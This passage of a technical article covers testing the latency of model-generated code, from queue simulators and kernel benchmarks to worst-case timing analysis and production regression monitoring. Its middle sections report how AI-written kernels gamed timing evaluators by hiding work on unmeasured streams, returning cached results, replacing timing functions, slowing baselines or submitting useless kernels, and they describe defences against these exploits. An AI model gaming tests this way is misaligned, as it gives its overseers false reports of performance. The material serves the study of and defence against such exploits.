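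| Full load test | Runs the server with a copy of the real database | 50 minutes | Hourly events, changes in traffic |

The queue simulator needs only one formula. If request *k* waits *W*ₖ and takes *S*ₖ to process, and the next request arrives *A*ₖ later, that request waits

*W*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *W*ₖ + *S*ₖ − *A*ₖ).

Using measured service times and recorded arrival times, the shop can run a simulator that calculates the latency of a million requests to a single worker within a few seconds. Before relying on the simulator, the shop can enter exponentially distributed service times with a mean of 4 ms and check that the p99 latency is near 92 ms.

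But the simulator assumes that service times stay the same under load. If four workers compete for memory, each request may take longer than it did alone, and a small increase can matter a lot when the workers are already busy.

Cheng and colleagues note that the detail a simulator needs also depends on which solutions the search may propose. A simulator that assumes every step takes 20 nanoseconds would be accurate for the version that compares every pair, but it would predict a fifth of the real time for the lookup table, where each step takes 100 nanoseconds. The simulator in the transaction study would not distinguish a schedule that mostly reads from memory from one that mostly reads from disk, because it assigns the same time to both. A simulator that is accurate for the current code may be wrong for the code a search finds, and the search will favour candidates whose running time the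 simulator underestimates.

Cheng and colleagues suggest using a search program to adjust a simulator until its latency and throughput match those of the real system. Developers would then have to compare the simulator with the real system again whenever the search finds a new kind of solution.

An early stage can also reject good candidates. GEPA tries each new program on a small sample of test cases and runs the full evaluation only if its score there improves. In the congestion control task, scores varied between runs because the simulator started data transfers at slightly different times. GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of the new programs, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to this noise. With GPT-5, all three GEPA searches ended with the published method's score of 68.97, while OpenEvolve's averaged 92.24. Some of the rejected programs were probably worse, so the share of wrong rejections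 is unknown.

Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several evaluations when scores are noisy. To check whether its early limits are loose enough, the shop can send a few randomly chosen rejects through the full load test. If any meet the target, the early limits are too strict.

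## Stopping generated code from defeating the timer

Even a long, realistic load test can produce a false pass if a candidate does part of its work outside the timed interval. Suppose a candidate for the shop passes each list to a background thread and immediately returns an empty list, which the thread fills in 250 ms later. A timer around the function measures 1 ms (illustrative), and the rankings are all correct if the evaluator checks them after the test. Every customer would get an empty page, but a search that rewards low latency will still build on this candidate.

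Most of the evidence on timing exploits comes from kernels for graphics processors, because researchers who work on them often reward measured speed directly. Many use KernelBench, in which a model has to write faster versions of 250 calculations written in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs. The evaluator compares the outputs and divides the original's running time by the new version's.

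Timing errors are easy to make on a graphics processor because the main program puts work into a queue, called a stream, and continues without waiting for the result. An evaluator that stops the clock at this point measures only how long it took to submit the work.

### Work outside the timed region

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels, using the measured speed-up as the reward. KernelBench's timer recorded the start and end of each run in the main stream only. The model learned to create extra streams, and the timer missed the work in them. Of its 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, producing an entirely artificial overall speed-up of 18 times. The researchers then changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish before recording the end. In the final evaluation, after this change, the average speed-up was 3.12 times and the median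 1.42.

A program can also postpone its work until after the clock has stopped. Some kernels returned a placeholder that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the correctness check read it. Users on GitHub found this flaw in *CUDA-L1*. The evaluator can prevent it by checking, before it stops the clock, that the output is an ordinary array with allocated memory.

Lin and colleagues found a less obvious case in SOL-ExecBench, their kernel benchmark. Programs can record a sequence of operations once and replay it to avoid the time needed to submit each operation again. In one submission, the recording was empty because one library had not passed a stream setting to another. The recording pass filled the output with correct values, but the timed replays did nothing. A programmer could make this mistake honestly, so the evaluator should not have to judge intent. It can overwrite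 the output with invalid values before each timed run and check it afterwards.

### Results kept from an earlier run

Evaluators repeat runs to reduce noise, so a program can calculate a result once and return the stored copy on later runs. Some kernels in *CUDA-L1* stored results under the memory address of the input. When new data arrived at an old address, they returned the old result, and a few of these wrong results were close enough to pass the correctness check.

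SOL-ExecBench prevents this by moving the inputs to new addresses before every timed run, but a program could still recognise the data itself, so the values have to change as well. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, has an optional second check that draws new inputs and shifts every fractional number by 0.01. It also has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones for each task.

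Storing results can be a legitimate optimization. If a third of the shop's requests are exact repeats, a cache saves customers time. The load test should then repeat requests as often as customers do, and the evaluator should check the answers from the timed requests themselves.

### Altered clocks and slowed baselines

If a candidate runs in the same process as the evaluator, it can change the evaluator. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a kernel can replace KernelBench's Python timing function with one that always returns zero. The evaluator then reports an infinite speed-up.

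A speed-up is a ratio, so a candidate can also raise it by slowing the baseline. In one of the attacks that Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to write, the submitted code searched the program's memory for the original version and made it do extra calculations before each timed run. The evaluator reported a speed-up of 93,862 times.

The shop's 100 ms limit is absolute, so slowing the baseline would not help a candidate meet it. But a slower baseline could help a candidate pass the relative check on developers' laptops, so the shop should run the two versions in separate processes. SOL-ExecBench also compares the memory addresses of its timing functions before and after each run to detect whether they have been replaced.

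### Lower precision and less work

A kernel can also save time by calculating at lower precision. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, so a kernel that mostly moves data may take only about half as long. The measured time is accurate, but the kernel has not done the work the task specified.

Whether the evaluator detects reduced precision depends on how much error it tolerates. For 32-bit results, CANN Bench normally requires an average relative error below 2⁻¹³, or 0.012%. Rounding a correct result to the usual 16-bit format causes an average relative error of about 0.017%, so it fails this test. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) allows an absolute error of up to 0.001. The same rounding would pass that test for any value between −4 and 4.

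Lower precision can also be a legitimate optimisation. Lin and colleagues allow it if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the result meets a tight tolerance. The task must therefore state how exact the result has to be, or the evaluator cannot distinguish an exploit from a legitimate optimisation.

The model in *CUDA-L1* reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer items at once. Similarly, a ranking function could rank only the first 500 of 5,000 products. To prevent this, the evaluator should set the input sizes itself and check the complete output.

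### Kernels that do nothing useful

Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for graphics processors. They found six kinds of hack, all involving a missing or useless kernel rather than a manipulated clock. Their first defence is a static check, which reads the code without running it. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and rejects the program if none of them leads to a kernel. The last column of the table follows from this rule.

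| Hack | What the program does | Rejected by the static check? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the existing PyTorch operation | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Calls the existing operation, then copies the result with a new kernel | No |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | No |
| Unused output | Runs a new kernel and ignores its result | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the new kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
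| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel but never calls it | Yes |

Because the check misses four of the six, a second copy of GPT-5 reviews the programs that pass it.

The scoring formula explains why a useless kernel is worth submitting. The reward for a correct program is

*R* = 1 / (1 + e^−(speed-up − 0.8)),

where the speed-up is relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. A program that calls an existing operation and merely matches the compiler's speed has a speed-up of 1 and earns 0.55 of a possible 1, while a wrong program earns nothing.

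These hacks defeat a test of whether a model can write kernels, but they don't necessarily miss a latency target. If the shop's existing function meets the 100 ms limit, a candidate that calls it meets the limit too.

### How often exploits occur

In the most detailed count, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise the problems in SOL-ExecBench and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) after automatic checks and a review by a language model.

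| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on extra streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Lowering precision really makes the kernel faster, so it does not falsify the timing. Not counting rejections for lower precision, about 8% of submissions were rejected for hiding work, storing results or altering the clock. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the checks can miss exploits and the researchers do not report how often the reviewing model was wrong.

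The share of exploits depends on how the evaluator works and how strongly its score influences the search or training. So the 14.5% is not comparable with the 32.8% in *CUDA-L1*, where training had rewarded the model for exploiting one particular flaw.

Exploits have also affected published results. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer system. After outside users tested the kernels, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results. Even accurate timings would not show a real speed-up for kernels that produced wrong results.

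Similar flaws are common outside kernel benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues asked three language models to cheat on 1,968 tasks in which an agent works in a computer terminal, and at least one succeeded on 323 of them (16%). This figure measures how many of the tasks are vulnerable to an agent told to cheat, not how often agents cheat without being told to.

### Comparing the defences

Each defence closes some gaps and leaves others open.

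| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime checks | Extra threads and streams, placeholders, replaced timing functions | Exploits that nobody has anticipated |
| Fresh inputs | Stored results | Work that finishes after the clock stops |
| Separate processes | Changes to the clock or the baseline in memory | Hidden work, changes to shared files |
| Review by a model | Suspicious code, including new kinds | Exploits hidden in compiled code |
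| Human review | Subtle exploits and disputed cases | Exploits in candidates that nobody has time to read |
| Timing the whole application | Hidden work, altered clocks inside the candidate | Small slowdowns, stored answers to repeated requests |

The clock has to run outside the candidate's process, because the candidate can alter a clock that runs inside it. Starting a new process for every candidate stops one candidate from affecting the next, but it doesn't protect a clock inside that process. Even when the clock runs elsewhere, the candidate may be able to change files that the evaluator uses. In one of the terminal tasks, an agent replaced a system program with a script that printed the expected answer. The safest arrangement is to put the clock and the expected answers on a different machine.

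A reviewing model can detect an exploit that no runtime check covers. In *CUDA-L1*, the review starts when a program's reward suddenly jumps. The model receives the new code and the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks. Li and colleagues also limit the influence of any one extreme score on training, so an exploit the model misses does less damage.

One check remeasures suspiciously large speed-ups on a second processor of the same type and accepts them only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This filters out lucky measurements, but an exploit would usually pass because it works equally well on both processors.

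Source code review fails when there is no readable source, as with some submissions to SOL-ExecBench that contained compiled machine code disguised as text. Gao and colleagues leave such cases to a human reviewer. Lin and colleagues reserve human review for kernels that might become new baselines, which keeps the workload manageable. The shop could likewise have an engineer read only the code it is about to accept.

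### Timing the whole application

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance a user would experience. Its 31 tasks come from changes developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. The evaluator inserts the generated kernel into the full program. A separate client then sends requests and measures the time until the first piece of text arrives and the average time for each further piece. Another test checks whether the language model's answers have become less accurate.

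Huang and colleagues argue that this defeats the main kinds of exploit. If a kernel moves work to another stream, the client either waits for the result or gets a wrong answer. A stored result soon becomes wrong because the inputs keep changing, and the kernel cannot reach a clock in another process. The argument is convincing for hidden streams, but the researchers report no experiments attacking the benchmark. For instance, a program could still store whole answers if the client repeated the same requests.

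The test also detects harm that tests of a single kernel miss. On average, the five models passed all the unit tests for 43% of the tasks but succeeded on only 19%, because many of their kernels slowed the program down or made its answers less accurate. One kernel passed its unit tests with tiny rounding differences, but these accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the language model did worse on a set of mathematics problems.

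The main disadvantage of timing the whole application is that a single kernel may contribute little to the total time. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the total, a new version that is 40% slower makes the whole program take only 2% longer. Huang and colleagues accept slowdowns of up to about 2% to allow for noise, so this version would pass. A test of the whole application shows whether users wait longer, but a developer needs a separate test to find which kernel slowed down.

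For the shop, the load test already provides most of this protection if the load generator runs on another machine and checks every answer. The candidate with the background thread would fail at once because its lists arrive empty. A candidate that answers first and does other work afterwards might pass, but that work still occupies a worker. At 200 requests a second, any delay this causes to later requests would show up in the measured latency.

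### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Developers usually repair an evaluator after someone notices an exploit. Zhong and colleagues instead look for exploits in advance with a loop of three roles:

1. A "hacker", a language model, tries up to three times to get a high score without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second model, the "fixer", changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
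3. A "solver" submits an honest solution. If the new evaluator rejects it, the system discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop then starts again with the repaired evaluator. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps it discover flaws that would otherwise take many attempts to find. When several tasks use the same evaluator, the fixers share their repairs.

The researchers ran the loop for about 24 hours on 100 KernelBench tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the result on a single task, multiplying two square matrices, because all 100 tasks use the same evaluator. Two stronger models wrote the attacks, some following one of 15 published exploit strategies and others without such a hint. An attack counted as successful if the evaluator reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

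| Evaluator | Published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hint, Claude Opus 4.7 | Honest solutions accepted, Gemini | Honest solutions accepted, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| After the last round | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After a further repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The middle row shows why the solver matters. The evaluator stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution, because the fixer had blocked PyTorch's standard method for adding custom kernels. Nobody noticed because the researchers, to save time, had used a fixed reference solution as the solver, and it did not use that method. When the researchers later showed the fixer honest solutions that had failed, it relaxed two of the defences.

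The zeros do not prove that the evaluator is secure. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against each version of the evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to the new defences. The hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped. The threshold also excludes small exploits. Code that hides a third of its work gains a false speed-up of only 1.5 times. That would not count as a successful attack, but it could bring a slow ranking function under 100 ms.

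The loop was less effective on Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and the success rate of attacks without a hint fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

If the shop runs such a loop, it should keep several legitimate ranking functions that work in different ways, such as one that uses a lookup table and one that sorts the list to find repeats. Every new version of the evaluator should accept all of them. The shop should also include a few slow but legitimate functions and check that their measured latency stays the same from one version to the next.

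### What strict rules cost

SOL-ExecBench forbids extra streams, which stops programs from hiding work there but also rules out some legitimate optimisations. Suppose a program has two independent 6 ms steps and the processor has room to run both at once. It could finish in 6 ms with two streams, but needs 12 ms under the ban. Lin and colleagues accept this loss because large AI kernels usually keep the processor busy and gain little from extra streams. They acknowledge that some submissions may be unable to reproduce the baseline they compete against.

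Waiting for all streams, as Li and colleagues do, would give the correct time of 6 ms, but the evaluator then has to find every stream the program creates. Gao and colleagues also restrict programs with several streams, because the software for their processors does not yet reveal all streams reliably.

SOL-ExecBench uses PyTorch's standard memory manager, which keeps freed memory for later use. This can disadvantage kernels written without PyTorch when a task needs more than half the processor's memory.

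A ban on background threads would be too strict for a web service, since a legitimate function may use them to fetch data in parallel. The shop can allow them and measure latency from outside the server.

### Results faster than the hardware limit

Lin and colleagues audit any kernel that runs faster than the calculated hardware limit allows. If the limit is 0.06 ms, a measured time of 0.01 ms means the measurement is wrong, the limit is wrong, or the kernel did different work from what the limit assumes.

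An audit is better than automatic rejection because the limit can be wrong. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. The original program performs the full multiplication, but the model in *CUDA-L1* wrote a version that skips the zeros and runs 64 times as fast. A limit based on the original's number of operations could flag this version, although it is correct and the speedup is real.

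The auditor can time the kernel again with an outside clock, check the outputs of the timed runs on new inputs, and read the code for lower precision or skipped work. If these checks find nothing wrong, the limit needs correcting.

Generated code can defeat the timer even when its measured time is above the minimum. If a kernel takes three times the minimum but hides half of its work from the timer, it appears to take 1.5 times the minimum and would not trigger an audit.

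The shop has no exact hardware limit for its ranking function, but it can estimate a minimum running time. If each lookup takes 100 nanoseconds, the illustrative figure used earlier, finding repeats among 5,000 products takes about 0.5 ms. If a candidate appears to process such lists in 0.05 ms, an engineer should find out why before the search builds on it.

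## Static limits before a run and monitoring after release

Even an accurate load test that no candidate can manipulate covers only the runs that took place. This isn't enough if a single late answer counts as a failure. The test also uses requests chosen before the release, and customers may send different ones.

### Why passing runs cannot prove a hard deadline

Suppose a controller reads its sensors and adjusts a motor 100 times a second, and it has met its deadline in all of a million independent test runs. The team can claim with 95% confidence only that at most about three runs in a million are late, by the same reasoning that gave the shop 299 requests for a p99 limit. The controller runs 8.64 million times a day, so that rate allows about 26 missed deadlines a day.

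Worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time from its code and a model of the processor, so the limit also covers inputs that nobody has tested.

### Calculating the limit for a small loop

In *LLTA*, Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026) present an open-source WCET analyser for two inexpensive types of microcontroller. They measured how many clock cycles each instruction takes on one, the ESP32-C6, which runs at 160 million cycles a second. Their figures are enough to analyse a small loop by hand.

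The loop goes through at most 100 sensor readings. If a reading is above a threshold, the program divides it by a scale factor. Either way, it then adds the reading to a total.

1. **Possible paths.** The analyser splits the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish, and records which block can follow which. Each pass through this loop has two possible paths, one with the division and one without.
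2. **Loop limits.** The analyser needs a maximum number of passes for every loop, here 100. The compiler can often work this out for simple counting loops. For other loops, the programmer has to write the limit in the code.
3. **Processor model.** The analyser adds up the cost of the instructions on each path, as in the table below.
4. **Longest path.** It then searches for the most expensive route through the whole program that respects the loop limits.

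| Instruction | Cycles with division | Cycles without division |
|---|---|---|
| Load the reading | 3 | 3 |
| Compare it with the threshold and branch | 1 | 4 |
| Divide | 10 | 0 |
| Add to the total | 1 | 1 |
| Move to the next reading | 1 | 1 |
| Jump back to the start | 2 | 2 |
| Total per pass | 18 | 11 |

The branch takes more cycles without the division because the processor always predicts that the program will not skip ahead, and a wrong prediction adds cycles.

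With 100 passes and two paths each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes, too many to list. The analyser instead counts how often the program takes each path. If *a* passes include the division and *b* do not, the problem is

maximise 18*a* + 11*b*, subject to *a* + *b* ≤ 100.

The loop takes at most 1,800 cycles, not counting branch misprediction. The processor mispredicts the last jump, which adds 2 cycles, so the maximum is 1,802 cycles, or 11.3 microseconds.

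The loop can miss a 10-microsecond deadline. But if no reading in the tests is above the threshold, every test run takes 1,102 cycles, or 6.9 microseconds, and passes.

A programmer may know that at most 10 readings can be high at once. Adding the constraint *a* ≤ 10 lowers the limit to 1,172 cycles, or 7.3 microseconds, and the loop then meets its deadline. This result holds only if the claim about the sensors is true.

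### When the limit is too loose or does not exist

A loop that repeats "until the sensor settles" has no maximum number of passes, so the analysis gives no limit. No analyser can find a limit for every program that has one, because that would require solving the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

Caches make the limit looser. The calculation above assumes that the instructions are in fast memory that needs no cache. If they are in the chip's flash memory, each cache miss adds 347 cycles. Suppose the loop fits into one cache line, the unit in which a cache stores data. If the analyser can prove that this line stays in the cache after the first pass, it adds one miss and the limit becomes 13.4 microseconds. If another processor core shares the cache and could displace the line at any time, the analyser has to add a miss to every pass, and the limit rises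 to 228 microseconds. On the ESP32-C6, only one core uses the cache.

Dynamic memory makes timing harder to analyse. The time needed to find a free block can depend on everything the program has allocated and released before. The analyser also cannot determine the addresses in advance, so it is harder to prove that data will be in a cache.

Hölscher and colleagues compared their calculated limits with measurements of 37 standard test programs on the ESP32-C6. The analyser marked one limit as unsafe, and the other 36 were above the longest of five measured runs. The typical limit was about twice the measured time, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 367, with the highest for a sorting program. Each program ran with only one input, which may not have been its slowest, so these ratios may overstate how loose the limits are.

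On the other microcontroller, the analyser marked eight limits as unsafe because of library code it could not fully analyse. Five of these were below the measured time, so the warnings were useful, but errors in the processor model itself would affect the limits without triggering a warning.

The shop's server has several cores, an operating system and a database, so a WCET limit for it may be impossible to calculate and would be extremely loose. The worst case can still affect which algorithm the shop chooses. A lookup table normally finds repeats among 5,000 products in about 0.5 ms, but if every product lands in the same slot, the function compares every pair, which takes at least 250 ms. Merge sort is slower on ordinary lists, but it never needs more than about 61,000 comparisons for a list of this size, or 1.2 ms at 20 nanoseconds each.

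### Proofs of running time

A WCET analyser can also give a wrong time limit if someone enters the wrong maximum number of iterations for a loop. If a language model writes both the code and the iteration limits, it could write "10" above a loop that runs 100 times, and the calculated time would be about a tenth of the true maximum. A search that rewards a low calculated time would favour this mistake.

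A proof that a computer can check removes the need to trust that number. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a checker for such proofs. To bound a loop, the proof uses a quantity that falls by at least one on every pass and cannot go below zero. In the sensor loop, this is the number of readings left, which starts at 100. The cost rules then add the costs of consecutive steps, take the higher-cost side of each branch, and multiply a loop's cost per pass by its maximum number of passes.

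Any program, including a language model, could propose the proof, because the checker verifies it with integer arithmetic and rejects it if a step fails. Dall'Olio also proved the checker correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proof limits the total cost of the steps, which limits running time only if the cost assigned to each instruction is at least the longest time it can take on the chip.

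Language models are beginning to do parts of this work. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses them to find the falling quantities. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses them to write proof scripts about real-time tasks, for example about the total time a task needs if a fault forces it to restart. Such a proof still needs the task's normal execution time as an input.

In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had models design a search algorithm and prove in Lean how quickly it finds the best solution. Of 15 runs with leading models on eight kinds of problem, 12 produced a checked proof. On one problem, the number of steps the new algorithm needs grows with the square of the problem size, while the number for a classical method grows exponentially. When the model had to do everything in one attempt instead of in stages, it copied the starting algorithm or left the proof incomplete.

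These proofs do not show that a run will meet a deadline. They limit only the average number of steps, so a single run can take much longer. They also count only the algorithm's tests of possible solutions, not the computation between them. In 3 of the 12 successful runs, the limit either was not polynomial or relied on computation that the proof did not count. The simulator in the transaction-scheduling study also left out some computation, namely the time spent choosing the order.

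Published examples of worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis applied to model-written code are hard to find. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) reports a worst-case execution time of 8.6 ms for generated firmware run in the QEMU emulator. QEMU does not reproduce the timing of a physical chip, so a time observed there is not a guaranteed limit on real hardware.

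### Vulcan and the narrow interface

Restricting what the model may write makes some guarantees much easier to provide. In *VULCAN* (EuroSys, April 2027; first version December 2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues first let Claude Opus 4.5 write caching rules without such restrictions. Several rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of extra memory per object but used up to 40, so the cache exceeded its memory limit. Four of ten rules written by a coding agent changed counters they were only supposed to read. Another bug, which released the same memory twice, went unnoticed because the tests never triggered it.

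In Vulcan, developers write the surrounding system, and the model writes only a small decision function. The function returns a number, either a setting (such as how many servers to run) or a score for ranking items (such as the objects in a cache). The model must write it in Anvil, a small language with no pointers, arrays, dynamic memory, recursion or unbounded loops.

Every valid Anvil program therefore avoids invalid memory accesses, leaks no memory and eventually stops, provided that the same is true of the library functions it calls. These properties don't limit how long the program runs. Three nested loops of 1,000 passes each will stop only after a billion passes, which takes one second at one nanosecond per pass. However, Anvil removes several obstacles to WCET analysis, so an analyser could probably calculate time limits for Anvil functions on a simple processor.

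Dwivedula and colleagues limited running time with ordinary timeouts instead. In the cache experiment, a rule had to process a million requests within 100 seconds. The searches produced rules for 32 combinations of workload and cache settings. The rules beat all nine existing methods in two of these combinations and ranked in the top three in 13.

Simulations with the new rules took on average 13.4 times as long as the baseline, compared with 1.0 times for a simple rule that removes the least recently used object. In one case, considering only five randomly chosen objects at a time cut the running time from 15 to 5 times the baseline, with little effect on the share of requests that the cache missed. The experiment scored the rules by that share, so it does not show whether fewer misses saved more time than the slower decisions added.

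The restrictions did little harm to the search in the other tasks. For cloud jobs on spot instances, compared with a simple greedy policy, Vulcan's policy saved an average of $7.12 per job, the policy from an unrestricted search saved $4.31, and Uniform Progress saved about $1.45. With several cloud regions, Vulcan's policy saved about 7% less than the one from the unrestricted search. Dwivedula and colleagues appear to have run each search once per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

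### Testing each change before release

The shop can tolerate occasional late answers, but its real traffic may differ from its tests. For example, a sale could double the number of long lists. Operators of large services therefore test changes before release and keep measuring performance afterwards. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does both.

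Continuous integration automatically builds and tests every code change. A performance gate adds a speed test to this process and blocks changes that make the program too slow. Meta's ServiceLab replays recorded requests to the old and new versions and compares the results. One trial takes more than an hour on average, so Meta runs many in parallel.

Parallel trials need comparable machines. In millions of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that measurements differ between two machines about as much as between runs on a single machine if both machines have the same machine type, processor design, operating system kernel and region, and automatic clock boosting is switched off. The memory manufacturer mattered less.

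Meta also lacks the capacity to test every change. ServiceLab estimates each change's importance from how often the modified functions run in production and how much processor time they use, then tests the highest-scoring changes. The shop could use a similar rule to decide which changes need more than its 15-second load test, and run the full ten-minute tests before each release.

Replaying real requests can cause side effects, such as placing an order twice. For Meta's largest application platform, ServiceLab discards database writes by default. This is safe, but it may keep some code from running, and the test cannot detect a slowdown in code that doesn't run.

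### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Meta releases new versions to its servers in stages and reverts them if their measurements get worse. Developers often put new code behind a configuration switch that selects the old or the new version. If something goes wrong, they can switch back immediately without releasing the software again.

Suppose the shop has grown to ten servers, each handling 200 requests a second. It should install the new ranking function on one of them and keep that server's load at 200 requests a second. If it instead sent 1% of its traffic to a spare server running the new function, that server would receive only 20 requests a second, and a queue that forms at 200 might never appear.

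The target allows 120 late requests per server in any minute. If the new version exceeds this for two minutes in a row, the shop can switch back automatically. By then, customers have sent 24,000 requests to the slow version, compared with 240,000 if the shop had installed it on every server. The new version should stay on one server for at least a day, so that the trial includes the evening peak and any hourly tasks. The old version must also work with any data the new one has stored, or switching back will fail.

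### Finding small slowdowns that last

An alarm for late requests can miss slowdowns that are each too small to break the target but can add up to break it. In the earlier example of one worker with a mean service time of 4 ms, a rise of about 1.6% pushed the p99 latency over 100 ms. Meta's serverless platform has about 800 slowdowns a year, and the median one raises processor use by 0.048%. Together, 34 slowdowns of that size would push the shop over its limit.

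Tests before release do not catch every slowdown. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) reports that some reached production despite automatic code checks, a static complexity checker and a large set of performance tests. Meta therefore also monitors its running services with FBDetect, which had been in use for seven years when Yoon, Wang and colleagues described it in *FBDetect* (2024).

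FBDetect regularly records which functions are running on Meta's servers. If a function appears in 8 of 100 samples, it accounts for about 8% of processor time. Measuring each function separately makes small changes easier to see. An increase of 0.005% in a service's total processor use is almost invisible, but if it comes from a function that uses 0.1% of the total, that function's use has risen by 5%.

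According to Wang and colleagues, 99.7% of the alarms that standard methods for detecting sudden changes would raise in Meta's data would be false, mainly because of temporary problems such as server failures and load spikes. FBDetect therefore checks whether the measurements recover without intervention. Of the slowdowns it finds in single functions, 34% are false because a developer only moved code from one function to another. To filter these out, FBDetect checks whether the total resource use of a larger unit, such as the calling function, has also risen.

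Smaller slowdowns take longer to confirm. For Meta's largest platform, one version of the detector checks every 30 minutes for changes of at least 3%, using three hours of recent data. Another checks every two hours for changes of 0.005% and needs up to ten hours of recent data. Both compare the results with the previous ten days.

The shop has far fewer servers and cannot match this sensitivity. Suppose its ranking function uses 8% of processor time and the shop wants to detect a rise to 8.4%. To make the difference three times the sampling error, it would need about 83,000 independent samples before the change and as many after it. At ten samples a second on each of ten servers, each set would take about 14 minutes to collect. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as long.

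Processor use does not include time spent waiting, for example for a database, so the shop should monitor latency as well.

### Choosing by the cost of one miss

The damage a single miss can do determines which approach is worth the effort. If one late run of the motor controller can destroy a $50,000 machine, 26 possible misses a day are far too many, even if none occurred in testing. The team should choose a simple processor and restrict the generated code to bounded loops without dynamic memory, so that it can calculate a WCET limit. It should reject any candidate whose limit exceeds the deadline, however fast it runs in tests.

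Suppose a late page costs the shop an average of 0.2 cents in lost sales. If a bad release makes 30% of requests late on one server for ten minutes, 36,000 pages are late and the shop loses $72. A staged release with automatic rollback is sensible protection against a loss of that size, and a WCET limit would cost much more than it saves.

A timer can also limit the damage from rare slow requests. If the new ranking is not ready 80 ms after the request arrives, the server can return a simple list of bestsellers. It then has to stop the unfinished calculation, which would otherwise delay the next request.

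The shop should use such a timer only in production. If it also ran during the search, a candidate that never finishes in time would return the bestsellers after 80 ms on every request and pass the latency test. The shop should also count how often customers receive the bestsellers, because a rising number means the ranking function has become too slow, even though every page still arrives on time.
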